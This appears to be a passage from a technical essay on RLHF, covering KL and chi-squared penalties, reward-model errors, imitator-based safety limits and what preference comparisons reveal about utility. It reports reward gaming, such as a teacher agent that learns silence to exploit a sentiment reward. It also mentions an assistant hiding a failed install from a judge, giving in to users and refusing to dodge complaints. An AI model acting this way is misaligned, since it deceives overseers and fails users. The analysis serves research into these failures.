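A safety filter illustrates Gans's proposal. The filter estimates the probability that a response is acceptable, and the system shows the response if that probability reaches a threshold. If showing a bad response is nine times as bad as withholding a good one, the threshold should be 0.9. If the two errors later become equally bad, the operator can lower it to 0.5 without retraining. A filter trained with the original nine-to-one weighting may not have learned to distinguish a response with a 50% chance of being acceptable from one with a 70% chance. Gans proves that if building preferences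 into training reduces the reward for learning fine distinctions, training without them is at least as good for every later decision. He notes that this condition can fail for some common ways of weighting errors.

He treats RLHF as another way of building in preferences. Suppose the base policy gives a detailed answer and a plain one equally often, and the developer weights thoroughness at 0.8 and simplicity at 0.2.

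| Answer | Thoroughness | Simplicity | Score for the developer's weights | Score for a user with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Plain | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

At β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the detailed answer 98.5% of the time. A user with the opposite weights then gets 0.37 on average, compared with 0.57 from the base policy and 0.78 from the plain answer.

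Gans proves that this loss appears whenever the two weightings have different best responses and β is small enough. As β approaches zero, the policy converges to the best response for the developer's weights, and the other user loses the difference in value between that response and their own favourite. The loss would disappear in this limit if the model could also write an answer that scored 0.95 for thoroughness and 0.9 for simplicity, because both users would want that answer and training for either would lead to it. For the same reason, a clarifying question has no value when one response suits every goal.

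Gans compares the trained policy with an ideal system that finds the best response for each user without using any resources, which makes choosing the goal late look better than it is. At β = 1, the user with reversed weights gets 0.53 from the policy trained for the developer's weights, 0.61 from one trained for their own, and 0.78 from the ideal system. About two-thirds of the gap between 0.53 and 0.78 comes from the KL penalty and would remain even if the policy were trained for the user's own weights.

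A real system would probably use best-of-n sampling. It would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a response that the base policy gives once in a thousand times, so the responses the base policy tends to produce limit this approach too. Gao and colleagues found that the selection also exploits errors in the scorer. Gans accepts that training preferences into the policy makes more sense when a system can draw only a few samples.

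Someone also has to supply the weights, and few users could put a number on how much simplicity matters to them. Even experts can use a flexible system badly. Gans cites a study in which many radiologists overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements. His model allows for such errors, and building preferences into the system can be better when people find the raw output too hard to use.

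*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) offers a compromise. It trains a policy to maximise a reward whose penalty coefficients are part of the input, so a developer can raise or lower the penalty for asking questions without retraining. This avoids drawing thousands of samples, but the policy has to learn in advance how to behave across the whole range of penalties.

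### When the prior or the user model is wrong

If the system infers the weights from what users do, then like the assistant in an assistance game, it has to start from a prior over goals and a model of how people with each goal behave, and either can be wrong.

In the Santa example, suppose the assistant believes that 95% of users mean the 1947 film, when only 70% do. Asking then appears to be worth 0.05, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the assistant guesses and users get 0.70 instead of the 0.90 they could have had if it had asked. Leaving a goal out of the prior is worse. If the assistant gives zero probability to the 1973 television version with Sebastian Cabot, that probability will stay at zero under Bayes' rule, whatever the evidence. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the language model propose new readings at every turn. The Minecraft study provides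 little evidence about wrong priors, because the training and test houses came from the same collection.

A wrong user model can make asking harmful. Suppose the assistant expects users to answer its question correctly every time, but they misunderstand it and answer correctly only 60% of the time. If the assistant follows their answers, it is right 60% of the time, and users get 0.50 after subtracting the burden of being asked, compared with 0.70 if the assistant had guessed. The proof that free information cannot hurt doesn't apply here because it assumes that users answer as the model predicts.

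Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a milder error, in which simulated users gave replies such as "I don't remember exactly" to 20% of questions. Their method still gave the most correct answers, or came very close. Such replies waste a question but don't send the assistant towards the wrong goal, as misleading ones would. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) warns that real users are often vague, unlike the cooperative ones in many simulations.

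The simulated user in the factual-question test was also less reliable than it first appears. It agreed with people on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, but people were satisfied in 74, so a simulator that accepted every answer would have done slightly better. When the simulator rejected an answer, people agreed in only 8 of 18 cases. Training simulators to be more realistic may help, but *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) acknowledges that its method depends on the biases of the language model that judges realism.

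Judges of the final answer have biases too. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got some of the best scores on the factual questions when it answered without asking for clarification. It tended to answer several readings of a question at once, and the judge did not penalise the extra length. A judge that reads only the transcript could also miss a failed software installation that the assistant had concealed, as a human rater would. Laidlaw and colleagues' hidden tests would catch the failure, but few requests come with tests.

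A user's behaviour can mislead the assistant even when the assistant observes it perfectly. If a user keeps rejecting a correct answer, the assistant has to decide whether the user wants something else or dislikes the truth. If its user model treats every objection as a sign of the user's goal, the assistant will learn to give in. Hindsight feedback could help during training, but only for choices whose results a simulator can predict.

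Leaving the goal open has one clear advantage over a fixed reward. If the assistant starts with the wrong idea of what someone wants, that person can correct it during the conversation, whereas a mistake in the reward stays in the policy until the developer retrains it. But a mistaken user model is harder to fix this way, because the assistant uses that model to interpret the correction.

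## What the limit on departure should measure, and whether it is needed

Developers limit how far training can move the policy partly to contain mistakes in the reward. But defenders of the KL penalty want it to protect several different things, and a limit on a different quantity would protect each of them better.

| What the limit should protect | What it should measure |
|---|---|
| Fluency | how improbable the trained policy's text is under the base policy |
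| Variety | how widely the trained policy spreads its probability |
| Knowledge and skills | how much the model changes on tasks outside the training prompts |
| Reliability of the reward model | how much more often the policy gives each response than the base policy did |
| Conduct people would accept | distance from people's own behaviour, not from a model of it |

The KL penalty that Korbak and colleagues defend covers the top two rows together. It equals the average of −ln π₀(y) over the policy's responses, which is high when the text is improbable under π₀, minus the policy's entropy, which is high when the responses are varied. For the other three rows, KL divergence on the training prompts is only a proxy.

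### Staying where the reward model has been tested

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak to keep a policy where its reward model is reliable, which is mainly on responses that π₀ often gives. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses. Its average error on the trained policy's responses is then at most

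ε · √C, where C = E[π(y)/π₀(y)], averaged over responses from π.

C is one plus the chi-squared divergence, written χ². It grows with the probability ratio itself, whereas KL grows with the ratio's logarithm. In the earlier bluff example at β = 0.25, a response that the base policy gives one time in a thousand becomes the trained policy's usual response. The KL divergence is then 6 nats, but C is about 820. The reward model's error is 0.095 on the base policy's responses and 2.7 on the trained policy's, 29 times as large and almost exactly the maximum the bound allows.

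The remedy changes one line of DPO. Where DPO treats β · ln w as the reward of a response, with w = π(y)/π₀(y), the new loss uses

β · (w + ln w).

Raising a response's ratio from 10 to 100 requires the implied reward to rise by 2.3β under DPO and by 92.3β under the new loss. The added w, which is the ratio itself, comes from a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can cut a response's probability to exactly zero, and the policy then no longer determines the reward. They also clip large differences between implied rewards.

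When rewards lie between 0 and R, the mixed penalty limits the growth in a response's probability to a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, while the KL penalty allows a factor of up to exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 11 and 22,000. In the bluff example, where rewards run from 0 to 3, the optimal policies compare as follows.

| β | Bluff, KL penalty | Utility, KL penalty | Bluff, mixed penalty | Utility, mixed penalty |
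|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.005 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

No value of β gets the KL-regularised policy above about 0.67, so the penalties don't differ only in strength. But the mixed penalty restricts a rare response whether or not it deserves its high reward. If the rare response really were worth 3 to the user, the policy under the mixed penalty at β = 0.1 would still give it only 2% of the time. Users would get 1.04 on average, compared with almost 3 under the KL penalty.

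Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of any rival policy. The penalty can hold the trained policy back, causing a loss of about β·C*, where C* is the rival's value of C. Errors in the reward can also mislead it. The penalty limits this second loss, because ε·√C − β·C is never more than ε²/(4β), where ε is the size of the reward errors. When β is chosen to balance the two losses, the limit on the shortfall is proportional to √(C*/n) for n comparisons. DPO's known guarantees instead require the data to cover every policy the network could represent, including bad ones.

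The proof assumes Bradley–Terry choices, comparisons drawn from the base policy and a network that can represent the ideal policy. The best β depends on C*, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose β from data. The guarantee is also limited for long texts, because C is never smaller than exp(KL). A rival 10 nats from the base policy has a C* of at least 22,000, so the guarantee needs a correspondingly large number of comparisons. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly against rivals that stay close to the base policy.

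Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a summarisation dataset. They used GPT-4o to judge how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, new loss | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The same β limits departure more tightly under the new loss, so these rows do not compare equal limits. The two methods perform almost equally well at their best settings. The new loss is more tolerant of a badly chosen β or of training for too long, which is useful because a developer who cannot observe true utility will often make both mistakes.

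### Limiting the situations a policy reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a chi-squared limit from a weaker assumption about the reward. It requires only that the proxy reward being optimised correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters.

Let ρ be that correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. A new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², so

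gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²].

With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation must raise the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. In the bluff example, ρ is higher, at 0.98, but χ² is above 800 at β = 0.25. The inequality then allows utility to fall by up to 0.46 standard deviations, and it falls by almost exactly that amount.

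For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the limit to the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They do so because small changes to each action can add up to a large change in the states the policy reaches. Suppose a controller moves a patient's glucose one step up or down with equal probability under the base policy, and training raises the chance of an upward step to 60%. Each action adds only 0.02 nats of KL, but after 400 actions the level is on average 80 steps higher, four standard deviations from where the base policy would leave it. The total KL of 8 nats reflects this drift, but the average per action does not. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty on action probabilities fails, in general, to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

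The occupancy measure has no simple formula, so they train a second network to distinguish situations the trained policy encounters from those the base policy encounters, and use its output to estimate the divergence. The table shows median true reward in two of their five test environments, with each penalty at its best strength. In the language-model test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

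| Penalty | Glucose control (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL between actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² between actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² between states and actions reached | −47.6 | – |
| Base policy, untrained | −72.6 | 16.37 |

For glucose control, only the limit on situations improved on the base policy. The two kinds of limit coincide for a chatbot that answers once, because the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. They differ when a model holds a conversation or uses tools, because its early choices affect the situations it faces later.

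On the language model, the choice between KL and χ² made little difference. The gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty. Using a penalty at all had a very large effect. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which a real developer cannot do.

### Close to the model but far from the people

Using the base policy as a safety limit assumes that the base policy behaves acceptably. Its good behaviour comes from imitating people, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to an imitator does not keep it close to the people being imitated.

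Training on human text makes KL(people‖imitator) small, but the safety argument depends on KL(policy‖people) being small. Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because its training data are too limited to rule the action out. The divergence from people to imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is a good one. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people.

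Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weighs every computable account of how people behave, giving shorter programs more weight. Each account has a variant on which people behave the same way until some event E and then start maximising the agent's reward. If describing the variant takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Both accounts predict the same behaviour until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can distinguish them. Once E happens, the agent can switch to near-optimal reward-seeking while adding at most Δ bits (0.69Δ nats) of KL in total, however long the reward-seeking continues.

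More training data barely helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Real language models are not ideal imitators, so they also ran an experiment. Mixtral, an open language model, played a student, and an agent built from it played the teacher. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's design capped its total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

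With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which gave the teacher half the maximum reward every time. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, after which silence was the obvious continuation and added little further divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's conversations better than those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time, and better than those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total allowance, so a small divergence per token gives little assurance against this behaviour.

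Cohen and colleagues note that exp(10) is about 22,000 and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from people's than from the model's. They accept that the experiment supports only part of their theory, because the simplicity of silence did not come from its being optimal. They call 10 nats a fairly tight limit, but this is debatable, because choosing the best of 60,000 samples also moves a policy about 10 nats, and few developers would call that cautious.

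A chi-squared penalty on the whole conversation would discourage this kind of switch much more strongly. If a model switches to always producing a behaviour that had a base probability of 1 in 22,000, the KL is 10 nats but C is 22,000. But the penalty would discourage a useful change of the same size just as strongly, and it would still measure distance from the imitator.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps every account of human behaviour that remains plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If three accounts give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the imitator assigns it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the true account is among those kept, the imitator never overstates the probability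 that people would take an action, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the people.

The imitator asks for help less often over time, but nobody knows how to build one at the scale of a language model. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a failure could be catastrophic. Even a perfect version would only rule out things the demonstrators never do, which isn't enough to give users what they value.

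### Training with a weak penalty or none

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a base policy. Experiments published since then differ on the penalty, depending on where the reward comes from.

When rewards are learned from preferences, researchers have mostly kept the KL penalty, though sometimes with a weight so small that it has little effect. Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005 in 2025, and Lamparth and colleagues used a KL penalty in 2026. Dropping the penalty is risky, as Laidlaw and colleagues showed in a language-model test where true reward fell without one. Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that stopping early might have avoided some of that loss.

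Researchers have been readier to drop the KL penalty when a program can check the reward, such as whether a sum is right. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) left the penalty out of all their main reinforcement-learning runs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The model improved on each new task, while its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy supplied answers, reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing older abilities.

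In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters with the KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic game, then measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks, including two safety tests. The balance between gains on the trained task and losses on the others was about the same with and without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

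Both teams conclude that on-policy data, meaning responses generated by the current policy, protects old abilities. Each update then shifts probability among responses the model already tends to produce. Suppose the base policy gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers produces a policy that gives A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, which is 0.92 nats from the base policy. Training the model to copy a textbook that always gives B produces a policy that is just as accurate but 2.30 nats from the base.

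Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding the base policy's wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from that policy. The tilted policy approaches the same distribution as β approaches zero, so on-policy training can in principle reach it without a penalty. Their convergence theorem requires a convex family of policies, but the policies a neural network can represent do not form one. In the toy experiments in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, variety nearly vanished as the penalty weakened, which shows that a real network can end up with a worse distribution.

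This argument does not apply to preference rewards. A checked reward gives every correct answer the same score, so the objective does not favour one correct answer over another. But a learned reward scores almost every response differently, so without a penalty the objective still favours the single top-scoring response, even if on-policy sampling slows convergence to it.

The evidence for training without a penalty is also limited in scale. Chen and colleagues trained for only two passes through the data, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their findings hold for frontier models. These runs show that small models can be trained without the penalty, but developers of the largest models may have reasons to keep it.

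It is also not settled that KL divergence is the right measure of lost knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in language models. They measured KL(π₀‖π), the reverse of the standard penalty's direction, though the standard direction still explained 93% in the toy task. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes forgetting as directly proportional to the divergence, but Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments. A developer worried about particular skills would do better to test them during training than to rely on divergence measured on a different task.

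A penalty can still be useful when the feedback only rules out failures. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study control tasks in which a supervisor presses a stop button when something goes wrong. In a simulated moon landing, a craft can avoid every intervention by never coming down. A KL penalty towards an earlier policy that already contains some information about landing helps to select a policy that lands. Rewarding entropy instead gives no such guidance, and can make interventions more frequent if its weight is too large. Similarly, a language model rewarded only for avoiding complaints could plausibly learn to refuse to answer, since refusing would often avoid them.

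### An experiment that could decide

Comparing penalties at the same β or the same KL cannot settle which is best, because the dispute is about what to hold equal. Laidlaw and colleagues came closer by comparing the penalties, each at its best strength, but they used a reward model in place of users' judgments.

A better test would start from one base policy, one set of comparisons and one reward model. Researchers would train policies with a KL penalty, with a mixed chi-squared penalty, and with early stopping but no penalty, each at many strengths. People who had not supplied the original comparisons would judge the results, ideally after seeing how the advice turned out. Every method would get the same number of human judgements for choosing its strength, so that a method that is easy to tune would get credit for it. A separate set of judgements would determine which method did best.

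The researchers should also know which rare responses the reward model overrates and which are as good as it predicts. Chi-squared should do best if most of the rare responses with high scores are overrated, and KL should do best if most are real improvements. If early stopping matched both, neither penalty would be needed for this purpose. Repeating the test on long tasks with tools would show whether it also helps to limit the situations a policy reaches.

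A different experiment could test the argument about imitators. Researchers could train a base policy on demonstrators who reliably avoid some simple behaviour, then fine-tune it with a reward for that behaviour and count how often it appears at each level of divergence. If the behaviour became common while the policy was within a few nats of the base, a tighter KL limit would be a poor substitute for a better imitator.

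## How much comparisons can reveal about utility

A better limit on how far the model departs from the reference model can reduce the harm from errors in the reward, but it cannot add information that the comparisons lack. Whether any method can maximise utility from comparisons alone depends on how many people provide them and on whether the consistency of their choices reflects how strongly they prefer one response to another.

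### What one user's choices reveal

If a single user follows the Bradley–Terry model, a developer with enough comparisons can recover the differences between that user's utilities. Gölz and colleagues note that these differences are enough to find the user's best response.

Comparisons show how much a user prefers one response to another only because the user sometimes chooses inconsistently. Suppose one user values three responses at 0, 0.1 and 1, and another values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. At κ = 5, the first user picks the middle response over the worst 62% of the time, and the second 99% of the time. If neither user ever erred, they would make identical choices, and no method could tell them apart from those choices.

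This doesn't matter if the policy can always give the best response, but a KL limit may rule that out. The developer might then have to choose between a policy that always gives the middle response and one that gives the worst and the best equally often. Always giving the middle response is worth 0.1 to the first user and 0.9 to the second, while the mixed policy is worth 0.5 to both.

Even a user who sometimes errs reveals little about the size of a large utility gap, because they nearly always pick the better response. At κ = 5, estimating a gap of 0.95 takes about 26 times as many comparisons as estimating a gap of 0.15 to the same precision.

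The link between inconsistency and intensity is also an assumption. In a Bradley–Terry model, each response has a strength, and its chance of being chosen over another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The usual version sets the strength to exp(κ·u), where u is the response's utility. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) also considers a version in which the strength is the utility itself. Suppose three responses have strengths of 1, 3 and 9. In the usual version with κ = 1, their utilities are 0, 1.10 and 2.20, so the middle response is halfway between the others. In the other version, their utilities are 1, 3 and 9, so the middle response is only a quarter of the way up. Both versions predict the same choice probabilities for every pair, so no number of comparisons can show which is right.

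### How the scale of the reward sets the strength of training

The fit recovers only the product κ·u, not the labeller's consistency κ and utility u separately. Scaling up the reward works like lowering β, as Lamparth and colleagues also point out, so the labeller's consistency partly determines how strongly training optimises the reward relative to the KL penalty.

In the political example at β = 1, the trained model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time if κ = 1. If the user has the same utilities but chooses more carefully, with κ = 5, the model gives the neutral answer 94% of the time.

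Rescaling the rewards to a fixed spread, as Ziegler and colleagues did, removes κ but introduces another arbitrary scale. If a developer rescaled each user's rewards separately, someone who barely cared which answer they got would influence their policy as much as someone who cared a great deal.

The problem is worse when a developer wants to add up different people's utilities. Suppose one user prefers A to B by 0.2 and chooses with κ = 5, while another prefers B to A by 0.6 and chooses with κ = 1. The fitted gaps are 1.0 in favour of A and 0.6 in favour of B, so their sum favours A, although B has the higher total utility. Gölz and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that everyone shares the same κ and has utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1. Their lower bound shows that comparisons can be insufficient even under these assumptions.

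### A limit on every method when users differ

Suppose a minority of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. Everyone else values a at 0 and each of the other responses at a small amount ε. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that a wins exactly half its comparisons:

minority share = [σ(κε) − ½] / [σ(κ) + σ(κε) − 1].

At κ = 5 and ε = 0.01, the minority makes up 2.47% of users. Its members almost always pick a, while everyone else picks it 48.8% of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons overall. Each user values the other responses equally, so those also tie with one another. Every win rate is therefore one half, but average utility is 0.0247 for a and 0.0098 for any other response, a ratio of about 2.5.

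If each user supplies one comparison, the data are just a series of fair coin flips. Swapping the names of the responses wouldn't change the odds, so the data can't identify a. With ten responses, any method must give at least one of them no more than a tenth of the time, and that one could be a. The method's average utility is then at most 0.0112, and the best response is 2.2 times as good. With 100 responses, the ratio is 2.5. As the number of responses grows and ε shrinks, the ratio approaches 2.53, the factor that Nash learning guarantees at κ = 5.

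Adding more users does not help, and neither does choosing each pair based on earlier answers. Brodkey and colleagues extend the bound to learners that choose pairs this way.

A difference of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 is small, but the same construction produces much larger losses when the majority cares more about the other responses.

| Value of other responses to the majority (ε) | Users who want only a | Average utility of a | Average utility of any other response | Ratio |
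|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.025 | 0.010 | 2.53 |
| 0.10 | 19.9% | 0.199 | 0.080 | 2.48 |
| 0.35 | 41.6% | 0.416 | 0.204 | 2.04 |

(κ = 5 in every row, and every win rate is one half.)

The last row describes a plausible population, in which about four in ten users love one response and the rest mildly prefer the alternatives. Picking the wrong response lowers the average user's utility by 0.21.

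The information disappears because the logistic function is curved. Gölz and colleagues contrast the logistic model with a simpler voting model, in which each user votes for one response with a probability equal to its utility. The number of votes for a response then estimates its total utility without bias, however much users differ. The same would be true if the chance of picking one response over another rose linearly with the difference in utility. In the first row of the table, a would then win slightly more than half its comparisons, and enough data would show that it is the best response.

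### Several comparisons from each user

A second comparison from the same user can break the tie. Suppose each user compares a with two of the other responses, and their errors are independent. Members of the minority pick a both times, and the others tend to reject it both times. At ε = 0.01, a wins both or loses both for 51.2% of users, compared with 50% for any other response in its place. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 13,000 users. At ε = 0.35, a gets the same result twice for 85% of users, and about two dozen users would be enough. In this construction, the mistakes that harm users most are also the easiest to detect.

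Gölz and colleagues do not make the strong assumption that a user's errors are independent. A user might form one ranking and answer every question from it. If three responses were equally good, then two-thirds of the time each would either win both its comparisons or lose both, even though the user had no strong preference. A method that looked for agreement between a user's answers would have to allow for this.

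Standard methods such as RLHF and Nash learning use only overall win rates, which don't reveal that the same people keep choosing response a. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bound applies to any method that seldom picks a response that loses to every other by majority vote, however many comparisons each user supplies. In their proof, they raise ε very slightly for the majority, so that response a narrowly loses every pairing but still has far higher average utility.

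A developer who wanted to escape the bound would therefore have to be willing to give users an answer that most of them voted against, whichever alternative it was compared with. Someone who cares about average utility should accept that, but someone who sees the comparisons as votes probably won't, and better statistics won't settle their disagreement.

### One labeller and many kinds of question

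Zhao and colleagues argue that comparisons can fail even when people agree about everything. They treat a pretrained language model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, which they call circuits, and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which question. The model can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so it must use the same strategy for many questions. In the analogy with voting, the questions are the voters and the strategies are the candidates.

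Suppose a model can answer maths questions either directly or carefully, checking its work, but cannot distinguish easy questions from hard ones in advance. Four-fifths of the questions are easy. The table shows two possible sets of values for the answers.

| | Direct, easy | Direct, hard | Careful, either | Average, direct | Average, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers fail on hard questions | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
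| Direct answers are slightly worse on hard questions | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In both cases, a labeller who never erred would prefer the direct answer on easy questions and the careful answer on hard ones. The comparisons are therefore identical, even though the careful strategy is better in the first case and the direct strategy is better in the second.

Zhao and colleagues' main theorem applies this reasoning to every pretrained model in their framework and every training algorithm, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected while the model trains. They prove that, for some utility function, the trained model always falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. The result requires far more possible questions than strategies or situations the model can distinguish. To prove it, they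 divide the questions into groups that the model cannot treat very differently, then choose utilities that make a different strategy best for each group.

The theorem describes a worst case, and nobody knows how to count a real model's strategies, so it can't be used to calculate a figure for an actual system. It also assumes that labellers make no errors. If one labeller followed the usual Bradley–Terry model with the same κ on every question, their errors would reveal the size of each gap, and the developer could choose the better strategy in the example.

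Zhao and colleagues reply that this reading of errors is hard to verify. They prove that preference learning can still fail badly if a response's strength equals its utility. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 then produce the same choices as utilities of 0.03 and 0.01, so comparisons do not show which questions matter more. Under this assumption, the worst-case factor grows at least linearly with the number of strategies. I think this is a persuasive warning against relying on the logistic curve, but it doesn't show that real labellers follow the alternative model.

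Zhao and colleagues have more limited evidence about language models. They took 50 maths and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one that backtracked to check or revise its work and one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs, both when given standard labelling instructions and when just asked which answer was better. They conclude that preference training discourages a habit that helps models solve hard problems.

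But when both answers are correct, it is reasonable to prefer the shorter one. The test leaves out the questions that a model gets right only by backtracking, which are the ones where a labeller would favour the answer that backtracks. Zhao and colleagues also did not train a model on these preferences to see whether its accuracy fell.

### Asking for scores

Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a little extra information could overcome their lower bound. Zhao and colleagues point to an encouraging result from voting theory. If people choose without error, a method that combines comparisons with a few numerical scores can keep the loss within a constant factor. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from 100 strategies to 10,000 would quadruple it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people could supply this information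 by flagging especially bad responses or by stating how much better one response is than another.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest telling labellers to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the maths example, the small differences would become ties, leaving only the careful answer's large advantage on hard questions when direct answers fail. The labels would no longer show that direct answers are slightly better overall in the other case, but missing this lowers utility by only 0.03. They accept that this works only when a coarse measure of success is good enough.

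Numerical ratings from everyone would break the tie in the κ = 5 example if people reported their utilities honestly and their errors averaged zero. With ε = 0.01 and a typical error of 0.2 per rating, about 3,700 ratings of each response would usually show that a was better, whereas no number of single comparisons would.

Scores are hard to compare between people because one person's 0.6 may not mean the same as another's. A rater who scores everything 0.1 too high does no harm if they rate every response, because the extra 0.1 cancels when the responses are compared. But a rater who uses the whole scale has more influence than one who stays near the middle, so the problem of scale returns. Scores also bring back the inconsistency that led Ziegler and colleagues to ask for choices instead.

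Ratings also give people a reason to exaggerate. If the majority in the κ = 5 example rated the other responses at 1 instead of 0.01, those responses would average 0.98 and a would look far worse. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people changed their annotations because they believed their answers would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgements to teach the system a norm they favoured. People can misreport comparisons too, but a single comparison leaves less room for exaggeration.

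Zhao and colleagues call for "grounded" scores and acknowledge that these must be a good proxy for true utility. Even a precise-looking score is a forecast if someone gives it before knowing how the advice turned out.

### Good and bad labels

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a label of good or bad for each response. Kim, Cho and colleagues say in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) that it gives robust results with such labels.

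The name comes from the psychologists who developed prospect theory. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, respond less and less to each further gain or loss, and usually feel losses more strongly. KTO takes β · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] as the reward for a response, as DPO does, and uses β · KL(π‖π₀), the average of that reward over the policy's own responses, as the reference point. Training raises

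- σ(reward − reference point) for responses labelled good, and
- σ(reference point − reward) for responses labelled bad.

The developer can give good and bad labels different weights. These weights and the shape of the curve are assumptions about people in general. KTO does not estimate them from the users who supplied the labels.

Labels can show that two responses are both good or both bad, which comparisons cannot. What this reveals about utility depends on the threshold people use for "good". In the κ = 5 example with ε = 0.01, suppose everyone labels a response good if its utility is above 0.5. Only response a ever gets a good label, so the labels identify the best response. If the threshold is 0.005 instead, 97.5% of users label each of the other responses good, and only 2.5% label response a good. The labels then strongly favour the wrong responses, whereas comparisons would at least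 have produced a tie.

The curve also flattens at both ends, so a label that strongly contradicts the current policy has little effect on training. This is useful if the label is a mistake but harmful if it comes from someone with an unusual need.

### What raters judge in an unfinished task

A rater who compares two parts of a longer task may be judging what has happened so far or what is likely to happen next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish several models of this choice. The usual model is partial return, the sum of the rewards within each part. Another is regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best available one:

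regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)], summed over steps t,

where V* is the best total reward achievable from a situation and Q* is the best achievable after taking a particular action there.

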